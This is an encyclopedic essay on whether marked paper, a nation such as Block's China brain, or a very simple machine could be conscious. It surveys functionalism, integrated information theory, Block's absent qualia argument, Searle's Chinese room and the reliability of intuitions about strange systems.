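# Could Pieces of Paper, a Nation or a Very Simple Machine Be Conscious?

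## What it would mean for pieces of paper to have experience

Philosophers of mind and scientists who study consciousness ask whether a heap of marked paper, a nation or a very simple machine could have experiences. The question arises because many of them think that a brain produces experience through the way its parts affect one another, and that what the parts are made of does not matter in itself. People with radios could affect one another in the same pattern, though far more slowly. So could slips of paper, if somebody kept changing the marks on them according to the right rules. Anyone who thinks the pattern is enough for experience has to say whether these arrangements would feel anything.

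The rough idea is old. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as a kind of adding and subtracting and likened a commonwealth to an individual human, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004). The computer scientist Aaronson gives a modern version in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* He imagines every person on Earth acting as one neuron in your brain by passing pieces of paper around, with the whole planet taking several years to simulate one second of your thought. He asks whether this would create your point of view. Popular Science's *Is A Simulated Brain Conscious?* also credits him with the simpler idea that if somebody can write a mind as code, somebody with enough time and paper could write it out in a notebook.

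A system has experience, in the sense philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. The felt qualities of experience, such as the way a toothache hurts, are called qualia. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a toy robot or a bowl of chicken soup, two examples from Schwitzgebel's *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014). People can calculate with pencil and paper, and the question here is whether any such calculation could involve felt pain.

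### Three cases

People who argue about paper minds often have different objects in view, and the reasons for and against them differ.

A few interacting slips of paper don't replicate any system known to be conscious, so anyone who takes seriously the idea that they have experiences is relying on a general theory that ties experience to a feature simple enough for a few parts to have. The best-known such theory is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its physical parts constrain one another as a whole. Schwitzgebel reports that Tononi defends the idea that a photodiode, a component that responds to light, could have a single bit's worth of consciousness. Someone who accepts that has little reason to dismiss the idea that three slips of paper could be conscious.

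The case for consciousness in an exact paper copy of a brain's workings is different, since it rests on the copy's likeness to something we already take to be conscious. "Exact" has to cover the inner workings as well as the resulting speech and movement. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a model that produces the same outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that need only match the outputs a "simulation". Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may capture the diarist's style very well, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. Aaronson gives a starker example, a lookup table much larger than the observable universe, with a ready-made response to every sequence of stimuli that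 your senses could receive. It would give the right answers without doing any of the brain's work. The philosopher Ned Block's imagined population of China, whose citizens do the work of neurons, belongs with the paper copy even though it is a nation.

An actual nation is a different case, because nobody built it to match a brain. Schwitzgebel proposes that the United States, with people as some or all of its parts, has a stream of experience in addition to those of its members. Since he cannot argue that it duplicates anyone's brain, he argues that it has all the kinds of property that materialists usually take as marks of a conscious being. Someone could accept that the paper brain is conscious and still think that the United States feels nothing, or accept that both are conscious and still think that three slips of paper could not be.

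### Which views make the question pressing

Materialism is the view that everything about the mind depends on physical things and their arrangement. A materialist would say that a pill ends a headache by changing the body, and that there is no immaterial soul left to feel the pain. In the words of IAI's *Consciousness, cosmology, and the collapse of common sense*, humans are "just complicated versions of jellyfish, snails, and lizards". Materialism implies that some arrangement of matter is enough for experience but leaves open which arrangements are, so it doesn't by itself settle whether pieces of paper could have experiences.

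Functionalists have a more definite proposal, which is that a mental state is the state it is because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately simple account of pain as an example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. Some kind of nerve activity may fill this role in humans, but if something made of silicon filled it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) mentions a further suggestion by Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, two of the philosophers who developed functionalism, that "Martian hydraulics" could fill such a role.

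Computational functionalism is the narrower view that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience. Putnam's early version treated a mind as a machine with a table of instructions, each specifying which state to enter and what output to produce, given the current state and input. In the encyclopedia's example, believing that it will rain would be a state that leads you to pick up an umbrella after looking at the weather report, provided that you are also in the state of wanting to stay dry. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much of the confusion in the literature to people who confuse the narrow view with the broad one. A functionalist could hold, for instance, that the role of pain includes the real workings of a body, which no calculation about a body supplies.

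The argument that paper could have experiences as brains do usually rests on substrate independence, the claim that a system's material does not matter to its experience so long as its organization is the same. A sum comes out the same on brass gears as on a silicon chip, and substrate independence holds that the same is true of feeling. Computational functionalists need further premises to make this argument. *From cacophony to hierarchy* separates several, each open to dispute on its own, including that the brain obeys the physical Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that a computation can reproduce whatever a physical system does). Someone who accepts them all will find it hardest to deny that paper could have experiences, because a clerk with pencil and paper can carry out every computation that a digital computer can, given enough time.

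Rejecting materialism does not necessarily rule out the possibility that pieces of paper have experiences. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, distinguishes the question of whether experience is something beyond the physical process from the question of which physical properties give rise to it. A dualist, who thinks experience is something beyond matter, may still believe that the laws of nature attach it to organization. Chalmers defends the principle that any two systems with the same organization, at a fine enough level of detail, have exactly the same experiences.

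Other views quickly lead to the answer "no". Type-identity theory, for example, equates every kind of mental state with one kind of state of the nervous system. If pain is simply the firing of certain nerve fibres, paper cannot be in pain because it has no nerve fibres. According to the encyclopedia, the theory seems to bar creatures with brains unlike ours from sharing our sensations, though some philosophers think it is less restrictive. Schwitzgebel likewise observes that most identity theorists allow that strange aliens could have experiences. Instead of pain, the aliens might have a state that feels very different but plays a broadly similar role. The theory therefore gives a stronger reason to deny that paper could feel human pain than to deny that it could have any experience at all.

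Biological views are stricter. The broadest is one that Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, calls the biological requirement: under our laws of nature, at least, nothing has experiences without having biological states. Saad formulates the requirement without defending it. It takes in philosophers who identify experiences with biological states, philosophers who think that biological states give rise to experiences as a further fact, and philosophers with hybrid views, on which, say, a functional role counts only when neurons fill it. Paper fails on all of these. A nation is harder to dismiss this way, because its members are alive, and Schwitzgebel has to deal separately with the complaint that the United States is no organism. (He asks why experience should require being one.)

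IIT fits neither camp well. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) notes that most people read IIT as incompatible with functionalism, because it requires a specific physical causal structure that standard computers lack. A follower of IIT would ask how the paper, the pencil and the clerk physically affect one another, and would care little about what program they were running.

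### Three slips at work

Substrate independence is clear only if "organization" is well defined, and Chalmers defines it. A functional organization is specified by the number of components, the number of possible states for each, and a set of dependencies. The dependencies determine how each component's state follows from the previous states of all the components and from outside inputs, and how any outputs follow from those previous states. The definition leaves open what the components and states are. A physical system has a given organization when we can divide it into the right number of parts, with the right number of states, so that the causal dependencies among them match those specified.

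Suppose three slips of paper each have a 0 or a 1 written on them, and a clerk updates them in rounds. A slip's next mark is 1 if the other two slips differ and 0 if they agree. If the slips start as 1, 0, 0, slips two and three agree, so the clerk notes a 0 for slip one. Slips one and three differ, so slip two gets a 1. Slips one and two also differ, so slip three gets a 1. The clerk then erases the old marks and writes 0, 1, 1. Applying the rule to these marks gives 0, 1, 1 again, so they stay the same in every later round.

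The slips can be marked in eight ways. Four of these patterns (000, 011, 101 and 110) never change. In each of the other four, every mark flips in one step, and then nothing changes again. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, the physicist Stoica (2023) describes a digital computer in the same terms, as a set of small two-state parts with a fixed function that takes each overall pattern to the next. His example of a pattern that leads only to itself is a computer that is turned off.

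The timing of the changes is part of the rule. To get 0, 1, 1, the clerk must work out every new mark from the old ones before writing any of them down. If the clerk changed slip one straight away and then consulted its new mark, all three slips would end at 0 and stay there.

In this system, the marks, the rule and the person applying it together determine which marks are written next. Different marks, or a different rule, would lead to a different result. But the 1 on slip one affects slip two only through a person who reads it and then writes, whereas neurons act on one another without a person in between. Whether such indirect influence is of the right kind is part of the problem of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation that it really carries out.

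The clerk's own state of mind is irrelevant to whether the slips of paper have experiences. *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* imagines a field of people who simulate a brain, down to each neuron, by raising and lowering flags according to rules, without any understanding of what they are simulating. These people are probably bored, but their boredom isn't evidence about whether the whole arrangement has experiences of its own. If a machine replaced the clerk and read and rewrote the slips, the question about the slips would be the same.

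### A brain's worth of paper

In a paper brain, a slip could stand for a synapse, the connection through which one neuron affects another. According to a report on brain computation from the funder Coefficient Giving, modellers often simplify a synapse by using one number, the synaptic weight, for the size of the effect that a pulse sent through it has on the receiving neuron. If the sending neuron had just fired, a clerk would look up the weight and add it to a running total for the receiving neuron. Further rules would determine when a total made a neuron fire and how the weights changed as the brain learned.

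The amount of clerical work depends first on the number of synapses. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* puts it at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives about 100 trillion dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit, for the human cortex alone. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10¹⁴ connections and each needs updating a thousand times a second. One second of brain activity then takes 10¹⁷ updates. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so one clerk making one update every second without sleep would need about 3.2 billion years. A billion clerks could do it in about 3.2 years if nobody had to wait for a slip to arrive.

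That is close to Aaronson's "several years", but the world has too few people to assign one to each neuron. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the usual figure of 86 billion neurons is not properly justified and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. With some eight billion people, each would have to play roughly eight to twelve neurons.

None of these figures is very reliable. At the top of AI Impacts' range for synapses, the lone clerk needs ten billion years. Coefficient Giving collects published estimates of the brain's work, in differing units, that run from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations a second. At the low end, a clerk doing one operation a second would need about 32,000 years to work through one second of brain activity. Coefficient Giving also cites a rough estimate of 10⁴³ operations a second for a model that follows single molecules, which would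 take the clerk about 3 × 10³⁵ years.

Slowness does not rule out the paper brain under Chalmers's definition of organization, which specifies how each state depends on earlier states but not how much time passes between them. Schwitzgebel imagines alien visitors who take ten times as long to think as we do, and expects us to grant that they are conscious. The lone clerk takes 10¹⁷ times as long. Anyone who claims that speed matters to experience has to explain why, and at what point between those two speeds it starts to matter.

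The harder practical obstacle is that nobody knows what to write in the rules. Chalmers thinks that the level of neurons is probably detailed enough, but Zanichelli and colleagues, who leave consciousness out of their report, say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The nematode worm *C. elegans* shows that more clerks wouldn't solve this problem. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. If each connection needed a thousand updates a second, one clerk making one update a second could work through a second of the worm's activity in 81 days. Yet the best models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe reproduce only some of the worm's specific behaviours.

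## The argument that a nation or a hand calculation would lack experience

The best-known argument that such systems would feel nothing comes from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Block begins with Putnam's early version of functionalism, which describes a mind by a table of instructions, called a machine table, with one line for each combination of state and input.

His example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and has two states. In state 1, a nickel (five cents) produces nothing and moves the machine to state 2, while a dime (ten cents) produces a Coke and leaves the machine in state 1. In state 2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to state 1. These four rules make up the machine's whole table. The two states could be anything, so long as they lead to each other and to the outputs in this way.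 Nobody thinks the machine wants a nickel in state 2, but functionalists of this kind make their claim about a vastly longer table that describes a person.

### The little men and the nation

Block then imagines a body that looks like yours from outside but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons activate the nerves that move the muscles. A crowd of little men (homunculi) works inside, each carrying out one line of your table, and a card on the wall shows the current state. If the card shows a G, only the "G-men", whose lines begin with G, watch the lights. When light 17 comes on, the G-man whose line covers it presses button 191 and changes the card to M. The men whose lines begin with M then take over. None of the men has to know anything about you, and each rarely has anything to do.

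In the other case, the people of China replace the little men. Block chose China because it had a billion inhabitants, which he thought might be enough. Its government agrees to run a human mind for an hour. Every citizen gets a two-way radio, connected to other citizens and to the artificial body, and satellites display the current state in letters visible from anywhere in the country. For that hour, the nation acts as the body's brain, and the body behaves as you would. Block sees nothing absurd in the radio link itself. He imagines businesses that remove their customers' brains for cleaning and keep them connected to the customers' bodies by radio, so that the customers can go about their day.

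Later writers often give each citizen the job of a single neuron, as Aaronson does with the population of the Earth. In Block's version, however, each line of the table specifies what the whole person does next, so only one citizen acts at each step, and no citizen corresponds to any part of your brain.

### The absent qualia argument

Block doubts that there would be anything it is like to be either system. His argument from that doubt runs roughly as follows:

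1. If functionalism is true, any system with your functional organization has experiences like yours.
2. Little men, or the people of China, could give a system your functional organization.
3. So if functionalism is true, a system run by little men could have experiences like yours, including pain.
4. That consequence is absurd.
5. We should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way of explaining the absurdity away or showing that it is misleading or irrelevant, and no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place.
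6. All three conditions hold for functionalism.
7. So we should not accept functionalism.

The rule in premise 5 is Block's own, and it is fairly lenient. It lets us keep a doctrine with absurd consequences if the doctrine has good support, as people did when they accepted that the Earth moves and gave up the intuition that it stands still. Block concludes that the burden of proof falls on functionalists, which is weaker than concluding that functionalism is false. He also says that his argument would be vulnerable if somebody explained the absurdity away.

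Pautz and Stoljar, in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, attribute to Block the firmer view that we should regard the Chinese system as having no experience at all. They also report that he grants it intelligence, beliefs and desires, because it has the right computational and functional properties for those. On this account, he disagrees with functionalists mostly about experience.

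### Was the organization really the same?

Block argues that an hour is long enough for the nation to share your organization, even though that organization also determines how you would react to a week with nothing but the *Reader's Digest*. He says that an organization consists in what a system would do in each state, given each input, as well as in what it actually does. If every citizen is ready for the whole hour to carry out his or her line of the table, the whole table is true of the system, although most of the lines are never used.

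Someone might also object that a flood of the Yangtze would disrupt the nation's calculation but not your brain's. Block replies that a bomb inside a computer could likewise stop it from running its program, but this wouldn't show that the computer had never run it. He also says that whoever describes a system chooses what counts as an input to it, and Block counts only the neural activity in the artificial body.

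The number of people needed is a more serious difficulty. According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that adequately representing the mind's complexity would take at least 10^30,000,000 homunculi. If a table has a line for every overall state, and each line needs its own person, then thirty independent yes-or-no facts about somebody's state already require 2³⁰ people, or about 1.07 billion. A nation of a billion would be too small to cover thirty such facts, even with no inputs. About 100 million such facts would bring the total to the Churchlands' figure. Nobody can comprehend a crowd of that size, so the Churchlands thought that our intuition about it had little force. Block says, about a different objection, that his argument requires only that such a system be possible. That would not answer the Churchlands'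 objection that we are in no position to judge the case.

Sayan replies that the Churchlands were wrong to assign a separate homunculus to every possible combination of input and state, and that far fewer could simulate a mind. The three slips of paper described earlier can be marked in eight ways, so a table for the whole system has eight lines and needs eight homunculi. Three could do the same work if each looked after one slip and applied the rule to the other two. With 100 million slips, 100 million homunculi could replace the Churchlands' 10^30,000,000.

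However, if the parts that the men look after are neurons, the system works inside much as a brain does. Block admits in a note that intuition "seems to founder" on a device in which a billion little men each simulate one neuron. Giving the men parts to look after brings the system within reach of a large enough population, but it also produces a system that Block himself found harder to dismiss.

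The difference also matters for Chalmers's principle, because he counts the components of a system and the states of each. A card that can show any one of an astronomical number of symbols is a single component with that many states, whereas a brain has billions of components. Chalmers can therefore deny that the men with the card feel what you feel, but if neurons are a fine enough level of detail, he has to accept that the men who simulate neurons do.

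### Do Block's three conditions hold?

Whether we have independent reason to believe the consequence depends on which functionalism is under attack. Common-sense functionalists take the roles of mental states from platitudes that everybody knows, such as that injury causes pain. Others, whom Block calls psychofunctionalists, take them from scientific psychology, including its discoveries about unconscious processes. A copy that matches you only in the platitudes may work quite differently inside, and Block sees no reason to credit it with a mind. He concedes that the case is different for a copy that matches you in every respect that psychology describes, because every psychological theory true of you is then true of the copy. For example, if remembering something means having stored a sentence that expresses it, and one of the little men has stored the sentence, then we may have reason to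 say that the system remembers.

Block does not extend this concession to feeling, because he doubts that psychology explains qualia at all. He points out that experiments measuring how perceived loudness varies with the strength of a sound would give the same results on a psychofunctional copy that felt nothing. He suggests tentatively that qualia depend on the physiological or physico-chemical nature of our information processing. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) reports that he now takes computational roles to rest on "subcomputational" realizers, and considers the chemical part of the brain's signalling a candidate for one that matters. Chemical signals let neurons inhibit each other, but Block admits that some electrical synapses allow this too. He says that if biology is crucial, finding out why will take a breakthrough.

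On Block's view, if you have a headache and believe that you do, a copy that shares your beliefs will wrongly believe that it has one too. This is awkward for Block, but he accepts it because he rejects the thesis that anyone who believes he is in pain must be in pain. He adds that the thesis would not rescue functionalism even if it were true. The copy would then lack the belief as well as the pain, despite being in the state that functionalists identify with the belief, so functionalism would be wrong about beliefs too. This is a fair defence against the charge of contradiction, but the copy would still insist that its head hurts, for reasons that match yours at every step that psychology can describe. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that absent qualia are logically impossible, though Block disputes his argument. If Shoemaker is right, a true functional copy of a conscious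 person must also be conscious.

As for explaining the absurdity away, the textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism* traces it to size. An intelligent being as small as a microbe, travelling through a human brain, would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals and might conclude that no intelligence could be present. The chapter suggests that we make the same mistake about China, even when each citizen exactly models one neuron. It offers this as a defence of functionalism about belief and intelligence, and leaves feeling for separate treatment, but size could mislead us about feeling just as easily. The explanation doesn't show that the nation feels anything. It doesn't have to, since Block's rule requires only that the absurdity be misleading. (Block himself remarks that a brain hardly seems a plausible seat of experience either, though each of us knows from our own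 case that brains can have experiences.)

Block also considers what he should say if X-rays revealed thousands of trained fleas in his own head, each carrying out one line of his table. He is unsure whether introspection would still assure him that he had experiences. If it would not, he ought to doubt that he has them. If it would, one system of this kind has experiences, but he thinks pressing the point would be like asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. He is right that the possibility of such a discovery proves nothing. But if introspection could settle the matter this way, he would have to admit that little workers following a table do not rule out experience.

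The remaining condition is that there is no good argument for functionalism, and Block's case for this depends on his having considered all the arguments. One is that functional definitions simply spell out what words like "pain" mean. Block replies that even if pain is by definition the cause of worry, and worry the effect of pain, it doesn't follow that pain is by definition the cause of something that is described without mental words. Another argument is that functionalism is the best available solution to the mind-body problem. Block answers that the best of several bad solutions may still be bad, and that the problem may have no solution of the kind philosophers want. These are reasonable replies to the arguments of 1978, but they don't rule out better ones, and Chalmers later offered an argument of a different kind, about replacing neurons one at a time. If it works, premise 6 is false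 and Block's rule no longer requires us to reject functionalism, however absurd it seems that the nation would be conscious.

### Searle's room

John Searle's Chinese room often appears beside Block's cases, because it contains a man who follows rules on paper. The man knows no Chinese. He receives questions in Chinese, looks up in a rule book what to do with the characters, and passes out answers that would convince a Chinese speaker. Searle's argument is about understanding. Zinbiel explains in *Searle's Inside Man* that Searle argued that if running the program doesn't make the man understand Chinese, then running it can't by itself make a computer understand Chinese either. The usual answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, book and paper understands. *Block's Reply* takes a comparison from Block, in which Bill has never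 sold uranium to North Korea but his company still might have. For the case where the man memorizes the book, *Four Challenges to Functionalism* answers that two minds would then share one brain. The systems reply blocks Searle's inference, but it doesn't prove that the system understands anything.

### A second of experience over a thousand years

The pen-and-paper argument is an objection to computational functionalism. The Co-Sentience Initiative, a consciousness research project, included it in a collection of 42 arguments for and against consciousness in digital computers, on a 2025 website called Computational Functionalism Debate. Vasco reposted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum with added remarks.

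If the computation a digital computer carries out is enough to give it an experience, a clerk who multiplies the same grids of numbers by hand produces the same experience. This would also apply to the computation that produces the feeling of being you during this second. Somebody could begin it by hand a thousand years from now and take another thousand years to finish. A moment of experience identical to your present one would then occur somewhere in the paper, and it would still feel no longer than a second. On the earlier assumption that one second of brain activity takes 10¹⁷ updates, about 3.2 million clerks, each making one update a second, could finish in a thousand years.

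This example avoids a complication in Block's cases, where the citizens and homunculi are themselves conscious. Putnam had already stipulated that nothing that feels pain can have parts that could feel pain separately, to rule out swarms of bees. Block calls this kind of stipulation ad hoc. The stipulation wouldn't rule out the paper case anyway, since a machine could do the writing.

Vasco rejects computational functionalism, arguing that digital computers perform only AND, OR and NOT operations and that it is hard to see how any set of these could be conscious. This argument is weak on its own, because it is also hard to see how any set of nerve impulses could be conscious. The project's short version of the argument also includes the objection that the experiences on paper would have no causal relevance to themselves or to anything else. A functionalist who identifies the experience with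 the pattern of marks can deny this, because the pattern helps to determine which marks come next.

*Four Challenges to Functionalism* suggests a reply that the project does not list. The chapter treats calculation with no natural connection to an environment as mere number crunching, and denies that the nation would have a mental life like ours without its robot body. One could say the same about a second of calculation on paper. But Block finds it plausible that if an accident destroyed your body while your brain was out for cleaning, the brain could keep almost all of its mental states. Shoemaker suggested to him that such a brain still qualifies because somebody could put it into a body without changing its internal structure. Clerks could also connect their calculation to a robot by radio, even if the robot took a thousand years to blink. If a possible connection is enough, the paper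 therefore qualifies too. A functionalist could instead require an actual past connection, which the brain had and the paper lacked, but would then have to explain why a brain grown in isolation could feel nothing.

### Accepting the result

The project describes two responses, and the simpler is to accept that the paper would have the experience. One can deny that this is strange, or deny that strangeness is a guide to truth, citing quantum mechanics and relativity. Someone who sets aside the strangeness of conscious paper can't consistently dismiss panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, merely because it is strange. This constraint seems acceptable, since one may still reject panpsychism for lack of evidence.

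Toby, another forum contributor, thinks that denying the paper's experience would be stranger than accepting it. Toby argues that if the brain obeys known physics, a pen-and-paper simulation of your brain would talk and think as you do. If this simulation were all that ever existed of you, all your thoughts and utterances would still have been part of the world, and Toby finds it hard to believe that you would never have been conscious. But Toby assumes that the simulation would have thoughts. Someone who doubts the paper's experience could accept that it would produce all of your sentences and still doubt that anyone was thinking them.

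Vasco replies that the simulation is impossible in practice. Describing a brain with even one bit for each of the smallest volumes that physicists usually consider would take 2.84 × 10¹⁰¹ bits, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. Toby answers that writing out a modern computer's work by hand is also impossible in practice, and that an approximation of the brain could be as accurate as one likes. Toby's reply is stronger, because the thought experiment already allows a thousand years of arithmetic, and a lack of paper is hardly a reason to rule out a larger calculation.

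Vasco's other, more interesting reply uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Vasco holds that simple logical operations on paper can follow the same steps as a digital computer, but can match a human only in inputs and outputs, as a giant lookup table could. If so, one can deny that paper and computers have experience without doubting that people have it. But a paper brain with a slip for every synapse, unlike a lookup table, would follow the brain's own steps at the level of neurons. Vasco therefore needs a reason to think that the steps that matter are below that level, or that the physical machinery itself matters.

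### Limits on speed and density

The other response is to add conditions to computational functionalism, so that a computation produces experience only if it is fast enough and physically compact enough. The project suggests that the thermodynamics of calculation, the physics of its heat and energy, might provide a reason for such conditions.

Block had already answered a version of this objection, that the Chinese system would be too slow to notice ordinary events, so nobody could converse or play bridge with it. He asks us to imagine intelligent beings so slow that we could communicate with them only with something like time-lapse photography. To the naked eye they seem almost inanimate, but speeded-up film shows them talking to each other, saying that they can make sense of us only by slowing down films of us. Block thinks it "crudely behavioristic" to treat time scale as all-important.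 His reply deals well with the complaint about bridge, which is about our convenience. It is less effective against someone who thinks that experience depends on a physical process running at a particular speed, because that person may also doubt that the slow beings feel anything.

Toby sees nothing odd in a moment of experience that takes a thousand years. Toby argues that if you travelled on a spaceship at close to the speed of light, every process in your brain would run slowly as measured from Earth, and you would still be conscious. Vasco answers that you would think and age at the usual speed in your own frame of reference, whereas computational functionalists must allow experience at any speed, however low, in the system's own frame. Vasco considers a cryopreserved brain the closest real case, and doesn't think such brains are conscious. Toby replies that Earth's frame is equally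 valid.

The spaceship example shows that an experience can feel a second long and still last a thousand years by someone else's clock, so the mismatch in durations is no objection to the paper. But it doesn't show that speed is irrelevant, because a traveller's brain keeps its normal pace relative to everything on board. The frozen brain doesn't show that speed matters, because its activity has stopped and its parts no longer affect one another as they did. A fair test would need a brain in which every process slowed by the same factor while the surroundings did not.

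The project identifies two problems with adding limits. The limits would be hard to justify, though they might lead to testable conclusions, and they would abandon some of the usual reasons for accepting computational functionalism, such as the idea that a computation is the same whatever carries it out. If consciousness required a minimum speed, two machines could run the same program from start to finish and only the faster one would feel anything.

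Percy (2024), who leads the project, found a wider pattern of this kind in computational theories of consciousness. Each theory he examined came under pressure to weaken its claim that consciousness makes a causal difference, its neutrality about materials, or its ability to avoid finding consciousness almost everywhere. Requiring a minimum speed or density helps a theory avoid finding consciousness almost everywhere, but it weakens the theory's neutrality about materials, because paper and pencil could never meet the requirement. Percy thinks some complex algorithms might avoid the problem, though none specified so far.

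## What intuitions about strange systems are worth

When people first hear that a nation or a heap of paper might feel pain, many are sure that it could not. Block's argument and the pen-and-paper argument both rely on that reaction. The reaction is evidence against such pain only if we would be less likely to have it in a world where the nation or the paper did feel pain.

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Schwitzgebel gives a general reason to doubt our intuitions about strange systems. Somebody with poor intuitions about cliff edges, picking berries or planning parties would soon get into physical or social trouble, so our intuitions about those things have to be fairly accurate. Nothing comparable corrects our intuitions about which aliens or computers would be conscious. This may be slightly too strong, because people do correct us when we misjudge whether they are in pain.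 But they do so by wincing and complaining, which teaches us to read winces and complaints, and that skill is of little use with a stack of paper. Schwitzgebel would still weigh our intuitions along with everything else, without treating them as solid evidence.

### Why the reaction could mislead us

In his *Monadology* of 1714, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another, but nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances and not to anything with parts.

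Materialists cannot accept his conclusion, because a visitor to an enlarged brain would be just as disappointed. Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, an abridgement of his paper, asks whether a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" is any more suitable as a seat of qualia than a crowd of little men, and grants that no physical mechanism seems very plausible as one, least of all a brain. People who knew less physiology did not find the brain an obvious candidate either. Schwitzgebel mentions in the interview that Aristotle took it to be an organ for cooling the blood, and that people in ancient China believed they thought and felt with the heart.

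The brain is the one mechanism we can independently check for consciousness, and its parts look incapable of feeling too. This is a serious problem for the intuition, because if mechanisms look incapable of feeling whether or not they have any, that appearance is very weak evidence that they don't. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 in 100 conscious mechanisms would seem incapable of experience once we saw their parts, and so would 99 in 100 unconscious ones. By Bayes's theorem, the impression then multiplies the odds that a mechanism is conscious by 95/99, or about 0.96, so someone who started at 50% would end up at 49%. The figures are invented, but anyone who wants to rely on the intuition has to explain why the two rates would be far apart when the brain itself looks incapable of feeling.

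Another difficulty is that nobody can picture how much would be going on. The Churchlands made this complaint about Block's crowd, and it applies equally well to paper, where most of us imagine a desk with some papers on it. If one second of brain activity takes 10¹⁷ updates, as assumed earlier, a clerk who used a fresh sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick for each update would fill a stack about 67 times as tall as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

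This is a reason to distrust our judgment about the paper brain, but not to reverse it. We can't picture the number of grains of sand in the Sahara either, and that is no reason to suspect that the Sahara has experiences. The difficulty of picturing large numbers also gives us no reason to distrust our judgment about the three slips of paper described earlier, since they can be marked in only eight ways and anyone can follow all eight.

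We may also go wrong by looking at one part at a time, because a whole may have properties that its parts lack. A person who looks at a slip with a 1 on it sees that it could not have a toothache, and then finds the same of the next slip. Leibniz's visitor searches the mill in the same way. But a single neuron presumably has no toothache either, and a single water molecule isn't wet.

The comparison with water is weaker than it first appears, because a physicist can explain how the movements of molecules make water liquid, but nobody can explain how the firing of neurons makes someone feel a toothache. A follower of Leibniz could therefore say that the visitor would find no perception in the mill even after understanding its whole plan. That seems as true of a complete wiring diagram of the brain as of a plan showing only wheels and levers. One can conclude, with Leibniz, that no arrangement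 of parts is enough for experience. Or one can accept that brains are enough and admit that a mechanism may have experience even if nothing in its plan shows it. In that case, the plan of the paper brain is no reason to deny that it has experience.

Schwitzgebel also suspects that we are prejudiced against things whose parts are visibly separate in space. He calls this bias "contiguism", by analogy with racism and speciesism, and suggests that it may be rooted in the basic workings of our visual system. He tries to weaken it by imagining aliens whose detachable limbs do most of their thinking. In the interview, he imagines part of your brain moving to your stomach while the stretched connections stay very fast. If you went on thinking and talking exactly as before, it would be strange to insist that a few feet of extra distance had ended your experiences.

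Contiguism could explain much of the resistance to calling a nation, or Block's citizens with their radios, conscious. It explains less of the resistance to conscious paper, because a clerk could keep all the slips in one pile and calling the pile conscious would seem no less absurd. Appeals to distance are also not always prejudiced. The claim that experience requires a fast and compact physical process is a theory that others can examine and perhaps test.

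These arguments most weaken our confidence in our intuitions about nations and paper brains, which are large, hard to take in at once and, in the nation's case, spread over a continent. Intuitions about a few slips of paper on a table are least affected, because only the argument that a brain also looks unlikely to be conscious applies to them with full force. Someone could answer that argument by pointing to everything a brain has that a few slips lack.

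### What each of us knows from the inside

Block concedes that brains also look unsuited to having experiences, but he thinks his argument survives this. Each of us has experiences, and we know that what we have in our heads is a brain, so we know that brains can have experiences even though nobody can say how. This gives us an overwhelming reason to disregard how unsuitable a brain looks. We have no such reason to disregard our doubt in the case of the little men. Block notes that his argument therefore depends on a fact about what is in our heads, and he sees no harm in relying on a known fact.

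The reply is correct about brains, but it leaves us ignorant about everything else, which is a weaker result than Block's talk of absurdity suggests. Somebody who has eaten one kind of mushroom without harm knows that it is safe, but doesn't know whether the other kinds in the wood are safe or poisonous. Similarly, we can know that brains have experiences without knowing whether paper does.

Our own case also doesn't show which feature of the brain is responsible for consciousness. You know from the inside that you are conscious, but you are a living body with neurons, a certain organization, a chemistry and an evolutionary past, all at once. Defenders of biological views and functionalists can both point to this case, so it doesn't favor either side. You also have to rely on other people's likeness to you to conclude that they are conscious. An exact paper copy of your brain's workings would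 be like you in organization and unlike you in almost everything else. Block needs a reason to think that this is the wrong kind of likeness, and he can't get one from knowing that he himself is conscious.

He could answer that when we know nothing about a thing, we should assume it feels nothing, as we do with gravel. This policy is sensible for most things, but it rests on the belief that experience is rare, not on the absurdity of conscious paper. It is also less persuasive for a system that somebody has organized exactly like a brain, since so few things are organized that way.

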